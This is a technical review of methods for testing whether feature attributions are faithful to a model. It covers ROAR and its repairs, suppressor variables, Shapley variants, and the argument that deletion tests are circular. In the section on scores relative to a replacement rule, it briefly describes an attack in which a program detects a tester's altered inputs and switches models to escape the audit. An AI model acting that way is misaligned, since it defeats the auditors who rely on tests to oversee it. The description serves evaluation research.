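| With and without retraining, most relevant first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With and without retraining, least relevant first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

When removed pixels were replaced with a fixed colour, the smoothed version of Integrated Gradients ranked last of the four main variants in one removal order and first in the other. When they were replaced with estimated values, the four variants ranked the same in both orders. This is good evidence that leakage caused much of the earlier disagreement and that a better replacement rule can remove much of it. It is weaker evidence that the tests measure faithfulness, since two versions of a test can agree because they share a bias.

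Correcting for leakage also makes no difference in the X-ray example, because the tester removes the same feature from every image, so the mask never varies and reveals nothing about the class. After the shadow is removed, the timestamp still provides the full 1 bit of information about the label. After the timestamp is removed, the shadow provides about 0.53 bits. The false attribution scores better because it leaves less information behind, even without leakage. Rong and colleagues' correction applies to the measurement of how informative the remaining pixels are.

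### Better scores for blurred attributions

Song, Cha and Seo (2026), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, ask whether an attribution can score better on ROAR while carrying less information about the model. They start from the data-processing inequality, a theorem stating that processing a signal can't add information about its source if the processor has no other access to that source. Let Z stand for the model together with the attribution method, A for the attribution of an input X, and Ã for a version of A that someone has altered without consulting the model or the data. Then

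$$I(Z;\tilde{A}\mid X)\le I(Z;A\mid X).$$

Their counterexample has two features, each decided by a fair coin, and a label equal to the first. A random variable Z determines which feature gets the higher score. The attribution is (2, 1) if Z is 1 and (1, 2) if Z is 2, so it reveals Z. The tester removes the higher-scoring feature. If that is the first feature, a new model can do no better than chance, which is 50% accuracy. If it is the second, the new model still has the first feature, which equals the label, and reaches 100%. The average is 75%.

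Suppose we now replace both scores with their sum and subtract a tiny amount from the second. The sum is 3 in either case, so the first feature always scores exactly 3 and the second just under 3, and the attribution no longer contains any information about Z. But the tester now always removes the first feature, so accuracy is always 50%. The ROAR score improves because the altered attribution ranks the informative feature first every time, as the false attribution did with the timestamp.

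Song and colleagues blurred attributions with a standard smoothing filter or replaced each attribution score with the highest one nearby. They used three image datasets, which were CIFAR-10, photographs of house numbers and photographs of 200 bird species. With nine kinds of score map (some of them controls that ignore the model) and three levels of removal, they made 81 comparisons, each averaged over five trials. Smoothing lowered the retrained accuracy, and so improved the test result, in 76 of the 81, and taking the local maximum did so in 74. On ROAD, the version by Rong and colleagues that guards against leakage, the counts were 78 and 76.

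These counts record only the direction of each change, and some of the changes were small. More fundamentally, losing information doesn't necessarily make an attribution less faithful. If an attribution method had all its signs reversed, flipping them back would add no information but would correct the ranking. Raw gradients are noisy, so a blurred gradient might be a better guide to what the network used. The inequality therefore supports Song and colleagues' limited claim that a better ROAR score is not by itself evidence of more information about the model, but it doesn't show that the blurred attributions were worse.

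A simpler comparison in the same paper avoids this difficulty. Song and colleagues removed pixels at random from the bird photographs, either scattered over the image or as a single rectangle covering the same share of it. Neither method uses any knowledge of a model, so blurring can't have uncovered anything hidden.

| Share of pixels removed | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
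| Scattered pixels: retrained accuracy | 75.6% | 72.7% | 71.0% | 67.7% | 62.0% |
| One rectangle: retrained accuracy | 65.9% | 43.8% | 28.2% | 17.1% | 5.3% |

At 90% removal, the shape of the gap alone makes a difference of more than 56 points, probably because of neighbouring pixels. Rong and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.89 between adjacent pixels in CIFAR-10, so a missing pixel's neighbours reveal most of what it contained. A rectangular gap removes those neighbours along with the pixel.

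This bears on the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad in the original ROAR experiments, where both seemed to remove whole objects. The two methods may have found what the network used, or they may have gained from removing compact regions, and comparing them with a control made of scattered pixels doesn't show which. Random patches of similar size would be a fairer comparison. Song and colleagues also found that the jaggedness of attributions accounted for 82 to 95% of the variation in retrained accuracy across their data sets and removal levels. They recommend reporting jaggedness next to the score, which lets readers see the bias but doesn't remove it. Their experiments cover only images.

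There was an earlier sign of the same effect. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) introduced an attribution method called InputIBA. In the paper's ROAR test on CIFAR-10, InputIBA did slightly worse than two methods with smoother maps, but it matched them after its own maps were smoothed.

### Negative scores that survive removal

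Cai and colleagues trace the poor results of gradient methods on ROAR to the order in which features are removed. Many attribution methods give negative scores to features that count against the predicted class. If the tester removes features from the highest score to the lowest, strongly negative ones go last, even though they may carry a lot of information about the label.

In one of Cai and colleagues' examples with handwritten digits, the pixels with negative scores in an image of a 7 form a 1. Their scores are negative because they count towards the class "1", so they are not removed. In an image of a real 1, the same pixels get positive scores and are removed. The altered data then contain this stroke mainly in the sevens, and a new network can learn it as a sign of a 7. Cai and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that features shared between classes in this way become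 more informative after removal. Like the leak through the mask, this happens because the removal depends on the class.

Results in the original ROAR paper fit this account. When Hooker and colleagues squared the scores of their three basic methods, which makes every score positive, all three went from worse than random to slightly better than random. But squaring alone performed far worse than SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, so negative scores can explain only part of the pattern. Others had already seen that the sign could matter. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* runs ROAR with features ranked both by signed scores and by absolute values.

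Cai and colleagues' simplest repair is to rank features by the size of their scores, ignoring the sign. They admit that this version remains sensitive to redundant features. Another repair, KEAR (keep and retrain), reverses the removal test by keeping the highest-scoring features, so high accuracy is good. This test had barely separated the methods when Hooker and colleagues ran it, but Cai and colleagues think that result came from comparing signed scores with unsigned ones.

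They tested three attribution methods on handwritten digits (MNIST) and on two collections of small photographs, CIFAR-10 and STL10. The table shows accuracy after removing 90% of the pixels and retraining, averaged over five runs.

| Data and test | Random | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ROAR (lower is better) | 78.6 | 88.9 | 89.3 | 97.0 |
| MNIST, KEAR (higher is better) | 78.6 | 94.4 | 97.3 | 99.0 |
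| CIFAR-10, ROAR | 63.3 | 74.1 | 84.2 | 79.5 |
| CIFAR-10, KEAR | 63.3 | 72.6 | 83.5 | 83.9 |
| STL10, ROAR | 60.2 | 62.2 | 65.9 | 60.7 |
| STL10, KEAR | 60.2 | 60.4 | 62.7 | 72.0 |

All three methods do worse than random on ROAR and better than random on KEAR. On the digits, Integrated Gradients is the worst method by ROAR and the best by KEAR. The tenth of pixels it ranks highest is enough for 99% accuracy, but the tenth it ranks lowest gives nearly the same accuracy.

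Cai and colleagues take KEAR's ranking as a sign that the repair works because they had theoretical reasons to expect Integrated Gradients to come first. They had no independent knowledge of which pixels the networks used, so the ranking supports the repair only for someone who shares that expectation. The expectation also failed once, on ImageNet with a network called SwinT, where Integrated Gradients hardly differed from random. They blame faults in the method, such as effects that cancel along its path from the blank image to the real one. They may be right, and they show pictures in which it highlights empty regions. But if they credit the test when the results match their expectation and blame the attribution method when they don't, the results can't do much to validate the test.

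### The repairs applied to the X-ray example

The X-ray example doesn't involve negative scores, so ranking by size changes nothing there. KEAR also fails on this example. The new classifier reaches 90% accuracy if the tester keeps the shadow and 100% if the tester keeps the timestamp. Higher accuracy counts as better under KEAR, so the false attribution again gets the better score.

Park and colleagues fix a different fault. They show that ROAR can't distinguish two attributions that mark the same pixels as relevant but weight them differently, if any one of those pixels is enough to tell the classes apart, because accuracy falls only once all of them are gone. Their alternative, GOAR, shifts the whole image in the direction opposite to the attribution instead of blanking out pixels, then uses an image generator to make the result realistic again. But GOAR also trains a new classifier on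 the shifted images, and that classifier can still learn the timestamp.

Cai and colleagues make a more promising proposal, KAFT-C, which limits how much the new model can learn. The tester keeps the top-ranked features and retrains only the original network's last layer, the classification head, with the other layers frozen. With a tenth of the training images and a tenth of the training rounds, this is about 100 times faster than KEAR. The result also depends on the original model, because the retrained layer receives only the frozen layers' output.

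Whether this lets the true attribution score higher depends on where the original classifier drops the timestamp. If the frozen layers don't encode it, keeping only the timestamp gives 50% accuracy after the last layer is retrained, while keeping only the shadow gives 90%, so the true attribution scores higher. If the frozen layers do encode the timestamp and only the old last layer gave it no weight, the new last layer can use it to reach 100%, and the false attribution scores higher, as before.

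Freezing more of the network makes such a switch harder, but it also leaves less of the network able to adapt to the altered images, which was the reason for retraining. Freezing every layer turns the procedure back into a deletion test. If no layers are frozen, careful replacement values can hide the mask and a different ranking can handle negative scores, but the new classifier will still learn to rely on the timestamp if it is the best clue left in the data.

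## The view that explanations should report what the data show

The objection to retraining tests assumes that an attribution should identify what the model used. Some researchers disagree because they think people who ask for an explanation mostly want to learn which features are related to the outcome. In their view, an attribution should identify informative features. They also criticise removal-based tests, but for giving credit to features that by themselves reveal nothing about the label.

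### Explanations for a bank and for a biologist

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, examine this choice for Shapley values. Calculating Shapley values requires the model's output when only some of the feature values are known, so the researcher has to fill in the rest. For interventional Shapley values, the researcher does this without regard to the known values. For observational ones, the researcher uses values that tend to occur with the known ones, so a patient with a large waist would be assigned a high body mass index.

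For a linear model with weight $\beta_i$ on feature i, whose average value is $\mu_i$, the interventional value is simply

$$\phi_i = \beta_i(x_i-\mu_i).$$

Interventional values give no credit to a feature with no weight in the model, while observational values spread credit over correlated features, including features that are not in the model. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model on health-survey data from 25,535 people to predict death within five years. The model used age, income, blood pressure and waist size, but not body mass index. Interventional values gave body mass index no credit, while observational values gave it some. The observational result is misleading about the model's inputs. But if designers leave out a sensitive attribute and the model still depends on it indirectly, through correlated features, observational values can reveal that dependence.

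Chen and colleagues argue that the right choice depends on the application. A rejected loan applicant, for example, wants to know what to change to get a different decision from that bank's model. The researchers trained a model to predict defaults on a lending site, then reset up to ten of each applicant's features to their averages, in the order given by each of the two kinds of Shapley value. The interventional ranking lowered the predicted risk much more than the other ranking did. This is in effect a deletion test, and its result was close to guaranteed, because the model is linear in the log odds and each interventional value equals the change in log odds from resetting that feature.

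A biologist looking for genes that affect a cancer's response to a drug cares little about any particular model. Chen and colleagues used real gene measurements from leukaemia patients to simulate a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to pick a few genes from a correlated group and ignore the rest. Observational values recovered more of the 40 genes than interventional values did. Interventional values did about as well once the researchers switched to an elastic net, a linear model that spreads its weights over correlated genes. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, whereas calculating the observational values had taken six hours.

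For most applications, Chen and colleagues still prefer attributions that are true to the model, because the goal is usually to explain the model.

### A condition on important features

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, a paper they revised in April 2026, doubt that this is what most users need. They propose a condition called the statistical association property. If an attribution marks a feature $x_j$ as important, then $x_j$ must have a statistical association with the target y that the model is meant to predict:

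$$e_j \text{ indicates importance} \;\Rightarrow\; x_j \not\perp y.$$

Here $e_j$ is the feature's score, and the crossed symbol means "is not independent of".

Their reasons come from how people use attributions. Suppose a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a good model will use age to adjust the reading. A doctor who sees age highlighted may reject a sound model, and a researcher may start looking for an effect of age that doesn't exist. Someone choosing a treatment may also be misled, because changing a feature can change the model's output without changing the patient's health. Haufe and colleagues think all these users assume that a highlighted feature is associated with the outcome.

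Age in this example is a suppressor variable. It has no association with the target by itself, but it improves predictions by helping remove noise from another feature. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) had already tested attribution methods on data with such variables and found that many methods marked the variables as important. The paper says that the size of the problem in practice is hard to estimate and may differ a good deal between applications.

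### The suppressor example

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, use an example with only two features. Let the label z be +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let n be random noise from a standard normal distribution. Then

$$x_1 = z+n, \qquad x_2 = n, \qquad x_1-x_2 = z.$$

x1 is like a microphone that picks up a signal and some hum, and x2 is like a second microphone that picks up only the hum. A model that outputs the sign of x1 − x2 is always right, while someone with x2 alone can only guess.

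If a tester sets x2 to zero, the model outputs the sign of z + n. That output is wrong only when the noise is larger than 1 and points away from the label, which happens 16% of the time. A new model trained without x2 can do no better, because the sign of x1 is also the best rule for predicting the label from x1 alone.

| Feature removed | Accuracy of the original model | Accuracy of a new model |
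|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| x2 | 84% | 84% |
| x1 | 50% | 50% |

The deletion test and the retraining test give the same result here, unlike in the X-ray example. Removing x2 lowers performance by 16 points in both, so x2 is important by both tests, but it does not meet Haufe and colleagues' condition.

Wilming and colleagues derive similar results for a more general version, in which the correlation between the noise in the two features can vary. Whenever the noise is correlated, deletion, gradients, LIME and Integrated Gradients all give x2 some importance. They conclude that a high removal score cannot establish that an attribution is correct, because the tests have the same fault as the attributions.

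The fault doesn't affect every version of the test equally. The difference appears when the data include a third feature that is pure noise and that the model ignores. If the tester removes x1 first, accuracy drops to 50% and stays there, so the curve is the same whether x2 or the noise feature is removed second. If the tester instead keeps only the top two features, accuracy is 100% with x1 and x2 but 84% with x1 and the noise feature. An attribution that assigns importance to x2, the suppressor, therefore scores higher on this version.

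Observational Shapley values don't satisfy the condition either, even though Chen and colleagues describe them as true to the data. Suppose z is 1 and n is −1.5, so x1 is −0.5 and x2 is −1.5. By itself, x1 points to the wrong label. Wilming and colleagues' formula, applied to the score x1 − x2, gives 0.27 to x1 and 0.73 to x2. The suppressor, x2, gets most of the credit because the calculation includes the case in which x1 is known, where x2 is very informative.

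### What a feature tells alone and what it adds

"Informativeness" therefore covers two quantities. In the example, the features together provide 1 bit of information about the label, which is enough to determine it. This total splits in two ways, depending on which feature comes first:

$$1 = \underbrace{I(x_1;z)}_{0.49}+\underbrace{I(x_2;z\mid x_1)}_{0.51} = \underbrace{I(x_2;z)}_{0}+\underbrace{I(x_1;z\mid x_2)}_{1}.$$

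x2 provides no information by itself, but it provides 0.51 bits once x1 is known, slightly more than x1 provides alone. Conversely, an exact copy of a useful feature is informative alone but adds nothing once the original is known. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (2024) concludes that neither kind of association, alone or given other features, implies the other, and that no single importance score can show both. *xplainfi* (2026), which describes a software package for such scores, adds that measures based on a model's loss of accuracy show importance under one particular scheme, such as shuffling or refitting, and are not general measures of statistical dependence.

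Haufe and colleagues' condition concerns each feature's association with the label on its own, so it excludes features that are informative only in combination. Suppose the label is the product of two fair coin flips, each coded as +1 or −1. Neither coin is associated with the label, but together they determine it. Under the condition, an attribution could not mark either coin as important, although a model that uses both is always right. Yet one of the uses that Haufe and colleagues discuss is the discovery of diseases that depend on an interaction between several genes. In the extreme case, where no gene is associated with the disease by itself, an attribution could not mark any of them as important.

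Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, accept that scoring features one at a time is not enough. (They also use a product of two coin flips, but with the 0/1 coding they print, each coin is in fact associated with the product.) Their main example is a patient who eats breakfast before a diabetes test. Measured glucose G depends on carbohydrate intake C, on whether the patient has diabetes (Y is 1 or 0) and on noise U:

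$$G = 85+0.4C+40Y+U.$$

A glucose reading of 130 is unremarkable after a large breakfast (an intake of 100), because the formula predicts 125 without diabetes and 165 with it. After a small breakfast (an intake of 10), the predictions are 89 and 129, so the same reading is strong evidence of diabetes. Under ordinary Shapley values, a large breakfast therefore counts as evidence against diabetes. This is a fair description of how the prediction works, but a careless reader might conclude that large breakfasts protect against the disease.

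Martin and Haufe propose to score each feature as if an experimenter had set the values of the others. This breaks the link between breakfast and diabetes that arises from observing glucose. Breakfast then scores zero, and the method credits glucose with the more precise reading that knowing about breakfast makes possible. The two coins keep their importance because each is a cause of the label. The researcher must know which variables cause which, though, and for most real data nobody does. The method also needs each feature to have a fixed meaning, which a pixel does not have.

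### Why an auditor may still care about a suppressor

The model in the example depends on x2 regardless of how much information x2 carries about the label. If the second microphone breaks and starts producing unrelated noise of the same strength, the model's accuracy falls to 76%, below the 84% of a model that never used x2. An auditor whose attribution gave x2 a score of zero would have had no warning of this drop.

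Haufe and colleagues acknowledge that a developer may want a list of every feature the model uses, for instance to remove the unused ones. If a hiring model gives weight to a protected attribute such as sex, they say one must still find out whether the model exploits the attribute or uses it to cancel an irrelevant difference in the other data. They are right to ask this, but somebody must first know that the model uses the attribute.

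They also ask whether "using a feature" has a clear meaning, since the output in the example is statistically independent of x2. The answer depends on what the experimenter changes. Silencing the hum at its source changes both microphones' recordings, and the model stays 100% accurate. Disconnecting the second microphone leaves the hum in the first, and accuracy falls to 84%. A deletion test does the equivalent of disconnecting the microphone, so it measures dependence on the recorded value, not on the hum.

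An experiment on photographs illustrates the difference. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs after adding a translucent watermark to some of the pictures. In one version, 80% of dogs and 20% of cats had the watermark, so it could serve as a shortcut. In another, half of each had it, so it carried no information about the class but could act as a suppressor. The scores below run from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect ranking of the two classes.

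| Watermarks in training | Test images like the training images | Test images without watermarks |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly on dogs | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Equally on cats and dogs | 0.89 | 0.89 |

Removing the watermark from the whole image is like silencing the hum. Only the network with the shortcut got worse. Clark and colleagues conclude that "correcting" a network that merely filters out watermarks would be unnecessary and might harm it. But they add that a change in a suppressor can also harm a model that uses it, which supports the auditor's case.

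The attributions barely distinguished the two networks. All five methods gave the watermarked area about twice the average importance in both cases, and the difference in training explained at most 3% of the variation. The methods gave the area even more importance in networks trained without watermarks. Clark and colleagues take this as evidence that the methods mostly respond to whatever stands out in a picture. Some of that importance may have been genuine, though, because adding watermarks also lowered those networks' scores, from 0.90 to between 0.85 and 0.87.

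### Describing a model and understanding a disease

An attribution that is right about the model may still be wrong about the world. In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Jin (2026) distinguish three claims: that the explanation is faithful, that the model is reliable (its predictions match the outcomes), and that the model reaches its predictions in the way that nature produces the outcomes. Neither of the first two establishes the third.

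They discuss networks that DeGrave and colleagues trained to detect a viral lung infection in chest X-rays. Heatmaps highlighted the left/right markers that technicians place on the film. Swapping these markers between positive and negative images changed the output far more than swapping random patches of the same size, which confirmed that the networks relied on the markers. The positive and negative images had come from different sources, and the networks lost about half their performance at new hospitals. A reader who took the heatmaps as information about the infection would have been badly wrong, even though they correctly showed what the networks used.

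Haufe and colleagues' condition would not have prevented this mistake, because the markers were associated with the diagnosis in the training data. They present the condition as necessary but not sufficient, and say that causal knowledge must come from elsewhere. The condition also doesn't establish which features a model relies on, since both the shadow and the timestamp in the X-ray example satisfy it.

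More testing may not expose a misleading feature. Oh and Jin suppose that the way patients lie for the scan matches the diagnosis in every population available to researchers. A model that relies on posture and a model that relies on signs of disease would then make identical predictions. To tell them apart, someone would need a scan of a sick patient positioned like a healthy one, or an image edited to show this, and would have to know enough about the disease to make that comparison. Oh and Jin accept attributions as a source of hypotheses about nature, provided that other evidence supports them.

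What counts as a correct attribution therefore varies with the purpose, and so does the place of a suppressor such as x2.

| Purpose | What the person needs to know | Does x2 count? |
|---|---|---|
| Getting a different decision from a model | How the output responds to each feature | Yes |
| Finding inputs whose failure would harm a model | Which features the model relies on | Yes |
| Choosing which columns to keep for a new model | What each feature adds to the others | Yes |
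| Finding a single marker for a disease | What each feature tells by itself | No |
| Finding shortcuts | Which features the model relies on, and why they are associated with the label | No |
| Changing the outcome itself | What causes the outcome | No |

A deletion test suits the purposes in the first two rows, if the replacement values are sound. Retraining suits the third, because the developer will train a new model. In the X-ray example, retraining would correctly show that the new classifier does not need the shadow. The other three purposes require evidence that removing features from a model cannot provide, such as where the images came from or what effect a treatment has.

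## The logic traps argument: testing one attribution method with another

A deletion test measures the model being explained, which is why it looked safer than retraining in the X-ray example. In a 2022 Association for Computational Linguistics paper, Ju and colleagues object to it for another reason. They argue that a deletion test is itself an attribution method, so using it to judge attributions means comparing one unproven method with another.

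A "logic trap" is a hidden false step in the reasoning from a test result to a verdict on an attribution method. "Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores" describes three, one for each common way of checking attributions: comparing them with human annotations, removing features, and testing whether similar inputs get similar attributions.

### Human annotations and similar inputs

The trap in using human annotations is to assume that a model decides as people do. To show that it may not, Ju and colleagues trained a BERT model on RACE, a set of reading-comprehension exercises, each with a passage, a question and several possible answers. The model got 65.7% of the exercises right. When they blanked out every question, it still gave its original answer in 64.0% of cases, and in most of these its confidence fell by less than 0.1. A person could hardly answer without the question, but a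 faithful attribution for this model might give the question little credit, and it would then score poorly against human annotations.

This experiment is itself a removal experiment. Ju and colleagues gave the model inputs unlike those in its training data, and concluded from its unchanged answers that it often did not need the question. This doesn't contradict their criticism of deletion tests, because they were drawing a conclusion about one model rather than ranking attribution methods. But they do treat a model's response to a removal as evidence about the model.

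When two similar inputs get different attributions, the model may have processed them differently, so the trap in stability tests is to blame the attribution method. To show this without relying on an attribution method, Ju and colleagues built a two-stage model. The first stage selects some of the words, and the second predicts the label from those words alone. On the SST-2 film reviews, the first stage selected 20% of the words.

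They then replaced words with synonyms, searching for variants that kept the predicted label but changed the selected words as much as possible. With 10% of the words replaced, 31.8% of the samples had a variant that shared no selected words with the original, even when synonyms counted as the same word. With 20% replaced, 50.5% did. An attribution that stayed the same for two such inputs would be wrong about at least one of them.

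The search looked for the worst case, and the model selected only about four words in a 20-word sentence, so a complete change was easier than it would be in a model that uses every word. The experiment shows that an unstable attribution can be correct, but not that it usually is. To reduce the problem, Ju and colleagues suggest testing attributions on models trained against such word changes and excluding low-confidence predictions. They offer no similar remedy for deletion tests.

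### The argument against deletion tests

Their argument against deletion tests has five steps:

1. A deletion test changes a set of features and records how much the output changes.
2. The recorded change is a score for how much that set mattered, so the test is an attribution method for sets of features.
3. If the set is a single word and the tester deletes it, the score is the same as the word's leave-one-out score.
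4. Nobody can show that this built-in attribution method is faithful, because nobody has independent access to the model's reasoning.
5. A good test result therefore means that an attribution resembles the built-in method, and does not show that it is faithful.

The third step is true by definition, because leave-one-out deletes one word and takes the fall in probability as that word's score.

Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, prove that leave-one-out gets the best possible result on two published tests. One test checks whether deleting the top-ranked word changes the predicted class. The other deletes each word separately and calculates the rank correlation between the resulting changes in the model's output and the attribution scores. On film reviews, leave-one-out scored exactly 1 on the second test, while LIME scored 0.527. A researcher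 choosing an attribution method by that test could therefore pick leave-one-out without running any model.

### Three methods and their favourable tests

Most deletion tests remove more than one word, so the match with leave-one-out is less exact. Ju and colleagues therefore ran an experiment to see whether the replacement rule still decides the winner. They trained a BERT classifier on SST-2 and compared leave-one-out with two other attribution methods:

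- Marg, short for marginalisation, has BERT suggest substitutes for the word and compares the original output with the average output for the substitutes, weighted by how likely BERT considers each one.
- HEDGE divides the sentence into smaller and smaller spans. It scores a span by replacing all the other words with padding tokens, which normally just fill unused space, and measuring how far the prediction is from the boundary between the classes.

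The tests changed 20% of the words in each sentence. In the table, "area" is the area under the deletion curve.

| Test | Leave-one-out | HEDGE | Marg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top words deleted: AOPC (higher is better) | **0.541** | 0.466 | 0.477 |
| Top words deleted: area (lower is better) | **0.526** | 0.638 | 0.588 |
| Top words replaced by BERT: AOPC (higher is better) | 0.378 | 0.324 | **0.391** |
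| Top words replaced by BERT: area (lower is better) | 0.666 | 0.702 | **0.617** |
| Unimportant words padded: AOPC (higher is better) | 0.935 | **0.978** | 0.928 |
| Unimportant words padded: area (higher is better) | 0.896 | **0.984** | 0.874 |

Leave-one-out, which itself works by deleting words, scores best when the test deletes words, and Marg scores best when BERT replaces them. HEDGE comes last in all four of these tests but first in the two that use padding. Ju and colleagues conclude that they can make any of the three methods score best by choosing how to modify the input.

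The results for HEDGE are weaker evidence than the others because the padding tests differ from the other tests in both the replacement they use and the words they replace, which are the ones the attribution ranked as unimportant. The first four tests therefore resemble comprehensiveness and the last two resemble sufficiency, and these measures can disagree about the same attribution for good reasons. Testing whether padding itself favours HEDGE would require padding the top-ranked words, or deleting the unimportant ones, and comparing the results.

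The reversal between leave-one-out and Marg does isolate the replacement rule. The table has no random ranking or margins of error, and one difference is only 0.013, but another group found the same reversal. In *Double Trouble*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) compared Marg with three versions of leave-one-out on film reviews and on e-SNLI, a version of SNLI with added explanations. On both data sets, Marg was the best of the four methods when BERT replaced the words and the worst when the tester deleted them. The areas under the curve for Marg and for leave-one-out by plain deletion were as follows (lower is better).

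| Data and test | Marg | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, words deleted | 0.473 | **0.424** |
| Film reviews, words replaced by BERT | **0.492** | 0.507 |
| e-SNLI, words deleted | 0.391 | **0.251** |
| e-SNLI, words replaced by BERT | **0.282** | 0.333 |

Pham and colleagues also found a fault in Marg that a test with the same replacement rule would tend to miss. One review calls a film "a good stepping stone" for its director. BERT predicts "stepping" from the other words with a probability of 0.979, so the average output over BERT's substitutes is almost the same as the original output. Marg therefore gives "stepping" a score near zero, however much the classifier relies on the word. The score stayed near zero even when Pham and colleagues randomised the classifier's weights. A test that replaces "stepping" with BERT's most probable word puts the same word back, so the output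 doesn't change and the score appears correct. This supports the charge of circularity better than a change in ranking does, because the test and the method fail for the same reason.

Outside the test that used BERT, they found no evidence that Marg was better. In a retraining test that deleted the top 10% of words, accuracy fell to 74.59% for leave-one-out and 76.22% for Marg, a small but statistically significant advantage for leave-one-out. The differences at 20% and 30% were not significant, nor were any differences in a version of the test that used BERT's replacements.

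### Scores relative to a replacement rule

The fifth step of the argument does not follow from the others. Let r be a replacement rule, S a set of features, and $x_{S\to r}$ the input after the tester has replaced the features in S according to r. The deletion test measures

$$v_r(S)=p(x)-p(x_{S\to r}).$$

For a given model, input and rule, this number is a fact about the model that anyone can check by running it. It may not capture what people mean by importance, but we don't need another attribution method to validate the measurement.

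A sentence of 20 words has 1,048,576 sets of words, counting the empty set, and each set has its own value of v. An attribution replaces these values with 20 scores. Leave-one-out gets its scores from the 20 single-word sets and can mislead when words interact. A deletion test checks whether the ranking also works for some of the larger sets, so leave-one-out can fail even when the test uses the same replacement rule.

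Zhou and Shah's results include such a failure. They deleted words outright, as leave-one-out does, and averaged comprehensiveness over every number of deleted words. Leave-one-out scored 0.509, behind Integrated Gradients at 0.525, SHAP (a Shapley method) at 0.612 and LIME at 0.682. If the test had measured only likeness to leave-one-out, leave-one-out would have come first. Likeness to the test may still have helped LIME, which removes about half of the words at a time and so samples the larger sets that the test uses. Integrated Gradients beat leave-one-out without deleting any words, but its lead was small, and leave-one-out did slightly better on sufficiency.

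The argument does establish that a score needs a stated replacement rule. The experiments support the claims that leave-one-out is better at identifying words whose deletion changes the output and that Marg is better at identifying words that matter when BERT supplies a substitute. The broader claim that leave-one-out is more faithful than Marg goes beyond this evidence.

The same dependence appears in the simplest possible model. In a linear model, replacing feature i with the value $r_i$ lowers the output by

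$$w_i(x_i-r_i),$$

where $w_i$ is the feature's weight. Suppose a lender's score is twice the applicant's years in their job plus their years at their address. An applicant has spent four years in the job and six at the address, while the averages are three and one. All of these numbers are invented.

| Replacement | Fall from replacing years in job | Fall from replacing years at address | Better first choice |
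|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 8 | 6 | Years in job |
| Average | 2 | 5 | Years at address |

Both rows are correct. The first compares the applicant with someone who has just started a job and just moved house, and the second compares the applicant with the average applicant. Off-distribution inputs don't cause the disagreement, because the same formula gives the score for every input. Someone who wants to know why the applicant scored above average needs the second row, whose values are the interventional Shapley values for this model.

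In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) also use linear models to argue that each replacement rule has its own best attribution. They show that replacing features with zero favours methods that multiply the gradient by the input. They also claim that adding random noise between 0 and 1 favours the plain gradient, but their proof has a sign error. Such noise is positive on average, so adding it to a feature with a positive weight raises the output. Starting with the largest weights therefore gives the largest area under the deletion curve, whereas the best ranking should give the smallest. Their broader conclusion still holds, as the lender's score shows.

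A true statement about altered inputs can still be irrelevant to the original prediction. Ju and colleagues describe an attack by Slack and colleagues, in which a program uses one model for ordinary inputs and switches to an unrelated one when it detects that a tester has altered the input. Every value of v is then a fact about the whole program, but it doesn't help explain how the program handled the original input. Ju and colleagues reply that anyone who inspected the program's structure would notice the switch, and they see no reason to use attribution methods without inspecting it. This reply is fair, and defenders of deletion tests can make it too, but it relies on evidence beyond the change in the output.

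### Rankings under many replacement rules

Picard and colleagues applied more than 15 attribution methods to a ResNet-50 and ran deletion tests on photographs with 11 replacement rules, including plain colours, random noise and shuffled pixels. The ranking of the methods changed considerably from rule to rule. Blücher and colleagues had suggested subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score to make rankings more stable, but Picard and colleagues tried a wider range of rules and found that this combined score still depended on the rule.

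Insertion rankings were much steadier for this network, though less so for a vision transformer, another type of image classifier. Picard and colleagues don't take this as a sign of reliability, because about 80% of the insertion score came from images unlike anything in the training data. They think an attribution scores well on insertion mostly by bringing the network back to familiar images quickly. In deletion tests, most of the score came from the early steps, when the images were still fairly normal.

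They also found a trade-off between removing information and keeping images normal. An image generator can fill gaps realistically, but it may put back the information that the tester removed. If a network recognises a husky by the snow around it, the generator may replace the snow with more snow. Picard and colleagues instead compute a replacement image for each network, designed to bring the values entering its last layer close to zero. This balanced the two aims better than the other rules did. But they didn't know independently which pixels the network used, so they couldn't show that the new rule ranks attribution methods correctly.

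A smaller study of medical scans found more agreement. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, tested attributions for a network that classifies breast MRI scans as malignant, benign or free of lesions. They replaced parts of each scan with black, white or the scan's own darkest value. They also tried attention masking, which blocks the network from using the removed parts and so needs no replacement value. The table gives the areas under the deletion curve for four of their attribution methods and a random ranking. Lower is better.

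| Method | Black | White | Darkest value | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

Gradient Attention Rollout and Grad-CAM take the first two places under every replacement rule. Their order changes, but their scores never differ by more than 0.010, and their 95% confidence intervals always overlap. Ranking the methods can make such small differences look important. These figures therefore support a more modest claim than that of Poolpol and colleagues, who say that the rankings depend strongly on the replacement rule.

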